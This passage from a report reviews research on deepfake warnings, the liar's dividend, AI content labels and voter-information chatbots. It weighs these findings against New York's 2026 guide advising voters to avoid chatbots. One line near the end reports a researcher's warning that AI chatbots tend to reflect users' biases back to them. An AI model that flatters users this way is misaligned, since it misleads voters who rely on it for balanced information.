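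Participants then rated on a seven-point scale whether the video was fake. The warning raised suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points and of the real video by 0.73 points. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, but the warning showed no sign of helping people tell the videos apart.

The second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect abortion rights. Among 1,925 participants who knew his party, the warning raised the share who thought the clip was fake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also reduced the share who correctly believed that he had ever supported access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points.

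These results apply only partly to the New York guide. The warning appeared directly above the video and gave no advice on what to do, whereas the guide tells people where to check. A voter might also read the guide days before seeing a suspicious clip. Ternovski and colleagues ran the experiments in 2020, when political deepfakes were uncommon. They caution that other ways of informing people might work better.

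A later experiment had more mixed results, because a general warning about deepfakes also reduced the effect of a real video. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a fictional local official apparently confessing to taking a bribe. Some first read a warning to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". Participants rated his guilt from −3 to 3. The warning lowered the average rating from 2.14 to 0.73 for the deepfake and from 2.18 to 1.49 for the real video, a drop about half as large.

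That looks like some improvement in discernment. But the warned participants were no more likely than the others to say that the deepfake was fake, so it is unclear why they relied on it less. The general warning did not make the real video seem more fake, although it had that effect in the Ternovski experiments. Each group had only about 40 people, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

Teaching people to recognize deepfakes may do more than just warning them. In a study of political deepfakes, both written information and interactive games made people better at spotting them, one of the researchers reports in The Conway Daily Sun.

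Research on misinformation in general has found that efforts to counter it can make people doubt true statements as well as false ones. Experiments in 2022 tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw these as posts on a mock Facebook page and then rated true and false statements. In the United States and Poland, most of the posts reduced belief in false statements, but most also increased doubt about true ones. In Hong Kong, the effects were not statistically significant.

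The message closest to New York's guide, a set of tips for spotting misinformation, slightly reduced Americans' belief in false statements. It did not significantly increase doubt about true statements in either the United States or Poland. These results are more encouraging for the guide than the overall pattern. However, the tips did not clearly improve people's ability to tell true statements from false ones, and the effects of all the messages had disappeared when the researchers surveyed the American participants again a week later. The Attorney General's office published its guide 20 days before Election Day, so it may have needed to repeat the advice as voting approached.

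Only the fact-checks improved discernment among the Americans. Nyhan, Stainfield and Weaver (2024), in *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation*, note that corrections given before or after people see a falsehood have also reduced misperceptions about climate change and public health. A county board that learned of a false text message could correct it the same way by publishing the exact claim and the correct polling place. The guide can't do this because the office wrote it before most of that season's falsehoods existed.

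### The liar's dividend

General distrust can also help people who have something to hide, because they can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. This advantage is called the liar's dividend. Voters sometimes dismiss genuine evidence without prompting from a politician. In January 2021, for example, some supporters of Donald Trump suggested that the video in which he conceded the 2020 election was a deepfake.

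In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured how much politicians gain by calling a real scandal fake, using five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal over insensitive or embarrassing remarks by one of four politicians, two from each party. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story fake. One version said nobody could know what was true any more, and another blamed political opponents. The comparison group saw no reply.

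When participants had read about the scandal, the claim that nobody could know the truth raised support for the politician by 0.19 to 0.24 standard deviations in the two main experiments. Blaming opponents raised it by 0.15 to 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Calling the scandal fake also worked better than apologizing.

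Video was much harder to dismiss. In a February 2021 experiment, neither blaming opponents nor appealing to uncertainty helped politicians after a video scandal. In November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but appealing to uncertainty still had no effect. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the earlier experiment to 8% in the later one. Schiff and colleagues suggest this and the partisan mood after an election as possible explanations for the change in results.

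Both experiments took place before most people had seen good AI video. Voters in 2026 had more reason to believe a politician who called a recording fake, so the protection that video evidence gave in 2021 has probably weakened. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with current audiences, though.

Some people look for better evidence than a politician's word when deciding whether a recording is real. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes how Ardol, a public figure in Sudan, dismissed an authentic recording as AI-made. Most people who discussed his claim rejected it because they thought AI could not yet produce the recording's inside jokes and local jargon. They were right, but the same reasoning would be less reliable with newer tools.

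The guide's warning that a polished video may be fake is accurate, but a candidate could quote it to deny a genuine recording. In 2024, the office suggested checking whether established news outlets have reported the same thing. This is a good safeguard because reporters can confirm a genuine recording as well as expose a forgery. A fact-check can also cancel the advantage a politician gains from a false denial.

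### What labels do to belief and sharing

Some experimental evidence supports New York's choice of the word "manipulated" in its required label. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI images, some labeled and some not. In their two experiments, labels reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

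In the first experiment, a label headed "AI-Generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, while one headed "Manipulated" reduced it by 0.27. The "Manipulated" label also made people less willing to share the post, but the "AI-Generated" label had almost no effect on their willingness. A voter may share a picture because it is funny or supports their side, so learning that AI made it might not stop them.

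*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites research in which participants took the strongly worded labels "Manipulated" and "Deepfake" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. Such a label would be fair on a forged confession but unfair on a campaign video in which AI had only filled in a background.

Labels can also reduce belief in accurate content. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that readers doubted headlines with an AI label even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. The readers assumed that AI had produced the whole story. Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading images, so their experiments couldn't detect this side effect.

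Other studies also found that labels change how people judge content more than what they do about it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a representative sample of British adults, found that labels had limited effects beyond lowering perceived accuracy. *From AI labels to trust* found that labeled videos seemed less authentic, but the labels did not directly change viewers' trust or intention to share.

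A label may not make an AI-written argument any less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Telling readers that an AI model wrote the message made no significant difference to how much it persuaded them. This is reasonable, since an argument can be good whoever wrote it. But a fabricated video misreports an event, so viewers ought to discount it once they know it is fabricated.

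### Labeled deepfakes and unlabeled content

Viewers do not fully discount a deepfake even when they know it is one. Some of Clark and Lewandowsky's participants read a specific warning that the bribery video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". In the second experiment, their average guilt rating was 0.62, compared with 2.14 for people who saw the deepfake without a warning. A control group that saw a version with the confession drowned out by noise averaged −0.29. By this measure, the specific warning removed almost two-thirds of the deepfake's effect.

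The video influenced even participants who believed the warning. However, the official was fictional, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some participants may have treated the confession as part of the story they had been asked to judge. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* had a similar result with a video of a witness making an accusation. A specific warning only partly reduced the video's effect on judgments of guilt, and undermining the witness's credibility as well did not make the warning more effective.

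PsyPost describes an American and Dutch experiment in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who recognized them as fake. Most of the damage had passed within a week, but a fake released two days before an election could still hurt a candidate when people vote.

A label can affect only viewers who notice it. Experiments usually show one post at a time with the label beside it, where it is hard to miss, so their results show roughly what a prominent label can do. A small label on a phone screen will do less. The American Prospect (2026) warned that many voters might overlook the small label on the Senate Republicans' Talarico ad.

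Labeling some items can also make unlabeled ones seem more credible, which researchers call the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect persists even after researchers explain how the labeling works. This is a serious problem for a state with a labeling law, because most AI campaign videos in 2026 carried no disclosure. The guide rightly warns that fakes may have no label, but that warning may not stop voters from taking a missing label as a sign that content is real.

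### Finding the answer at an official source

The fourth premise is strongest for voting information. The office that publishes a registration deadline also administers it, so States United expects any change to appear there first. No other source has the same legal responsibility to be accurate about a voter's jurisdiction. But election websites vary in quality, and even a correct page helps only people who can find and understand it.

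In the California experiment, the official guide helped participants answer questions about ballot measures, but they still made mistakes. They had the guide open beside the questions and earned 20 cents for each right answer, and they answered 82% of the basic questions and 76% of the harder ones correctly. Such questions are harder than questions about election dates. When participants took a similar quiz about a week later without any source to consult, their average accuracy was 12 percentage points lower.

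Forgers can also imitate official sources. A text message falsely claiming that a polling place has changed can link to a copy of the election board's website, so a voter who uses the link to check the claim will find it repeated there. Voters are safer if they ignore any link or phone number in the message and contact the board independently. The guide makes this easier by directing people to the state board's list of county offices, as *New York warns voters to verify AI-generated election claims before sharing* reported.

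Looking for an address that ends in ".gov" also helps, because only government bodies can register one. But the New York City Board of Elections uses a ".nyc" address, which any city resident or business can register. City voters who trust only ".gov" addresses would therefore reject the board's real site, and they could end up on a false one if they trusted any ".nyc" address instead.

Language is another barrier. Federal law requires election offices to provide materials in languages other than English where enough voters need them. In parts of New York City, these languages include Spanish, Chinese, Korean and Bengali. Voters who speak other languages rely more on relatives, community groups or translation software. Some will ask a chatbot because it replies in their language, although the 2026 tests found that chatbots gave worse voting answers in Spanish than in English.

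### The case for avoiding chatbots

The guide's rule against using chatbots for voting information makes sense because a wrong deadline can keep someone from voting, while the official answer is free and takes a few minutes to find. A voter who asks a chatbot for the registration deadline and then confirms it with the board could have gone straight to the board.

A short rule is also easier to remember than a list of exceptions. Voters would have trouble applying a rule that allowed only easy questions, because they often can't tell which questions are easy. Someone asking how to return a mail ballot may not realize that the answer depends on a postmark.

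The argument is weaker for people who would not otherwise consult the board. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, said of researching candidates in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) that "it is important to think about what is the alternative", and pointed out that few voters will spend hours in a county clerk's office. A voter who avoids chatbots may ask a friend, trust a campaign flyer or leave part of the ballot blank.

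### BallotBot and learning about ballot measures

Ash and colleagues built and tested BallotBot, a chatbot that used a small OpenAI model to answer questions about a ballot measure using California's official voter guide. The measures concerned the minimum wage, rent control, and penalties for theft and drug crimes. They randomly assigned 1,463 voters to use either BallotBot or the digital version of the guide, and asked each voter five multiple-choice questions about one measure.

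Two of the questions were basic, with answers in the first page or two of the guide. BallotBot made no difference to accuracy on these, and its users took about five seconds longer per question. The other three were in-depth, with answers further into the guide. On those, BallotBot raised accuracy from 75.7% to 89.4%, and its users were about seven seconds faster. They were also about half as likely to feel highly certain of a wrong answer.

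BallotBot users were also more curious, with about 12% opening information on another measure at the end of the survey, compared with 7% of those who had the guide. But the gain in knowledge did not last, and a week later, without access to either source, the two groups scored about the same. The researchers found no clear effect on turnout or how people voted.

The experiment is good evidence that using a chatbot in an election isn't always a mistake, but much weaker evidence for asking ChatGPT or Gemini about a deadline. BallotBot worked from one official document, while an ordinary chatbot may draw on old or unreliable web pages. The board's website also states when to register in a line or two, which makes that question similar to the basic ones, on which BallotBot gave no advantage.

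Two other studies support using chatbots to learn about choices on the ballot. The Stanford team tested an AI voter guide that used data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site, with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Its users reported a higher likelihood of voting than people who consulted their usual sources, and they chose candidates who more closely matched their policy preferences. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people preferred a chatbot's explanations to those of a traditional tool that matches voters with parties, which they found overwhelming. Both studies tested systems built for this purpose rather than general-purpose chatbots, and the Stanford finding about voting is based on what users said they intended to do.

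Many people were already using general chatbots to help choose candidates in 2026. Rikki Powers, a Maryland Democrat, spent about 20 hours researching his previous ballot and one hour on this one with Claude, he told the New York Times in the article the Inquirer republished. He checked some of the links. Chris Johnson of Atlanta asked ChatGPT which candidate was the most libertarian and was not sure everything it told him was correct. David Rand, a Cornell University professor who also used AI to choose candidates, warned that AI tends to reflect users' biases back to them.

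The office's advice is therefore sound for dates, places and requirements, where an official answer exists and a mistake can be irreversible. But it is too broad when applied to ballot measures and candidates' positions. A county board won't explain how a rent control measure might affect housing, and a chatbot can help a voter find and understand the official analysis. The voter can then read the passage the chatbot cites before deciding.

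A complete ban would also be hard for voters to follow, because someone who searches for the board's website may read an AI summary before reaching it.
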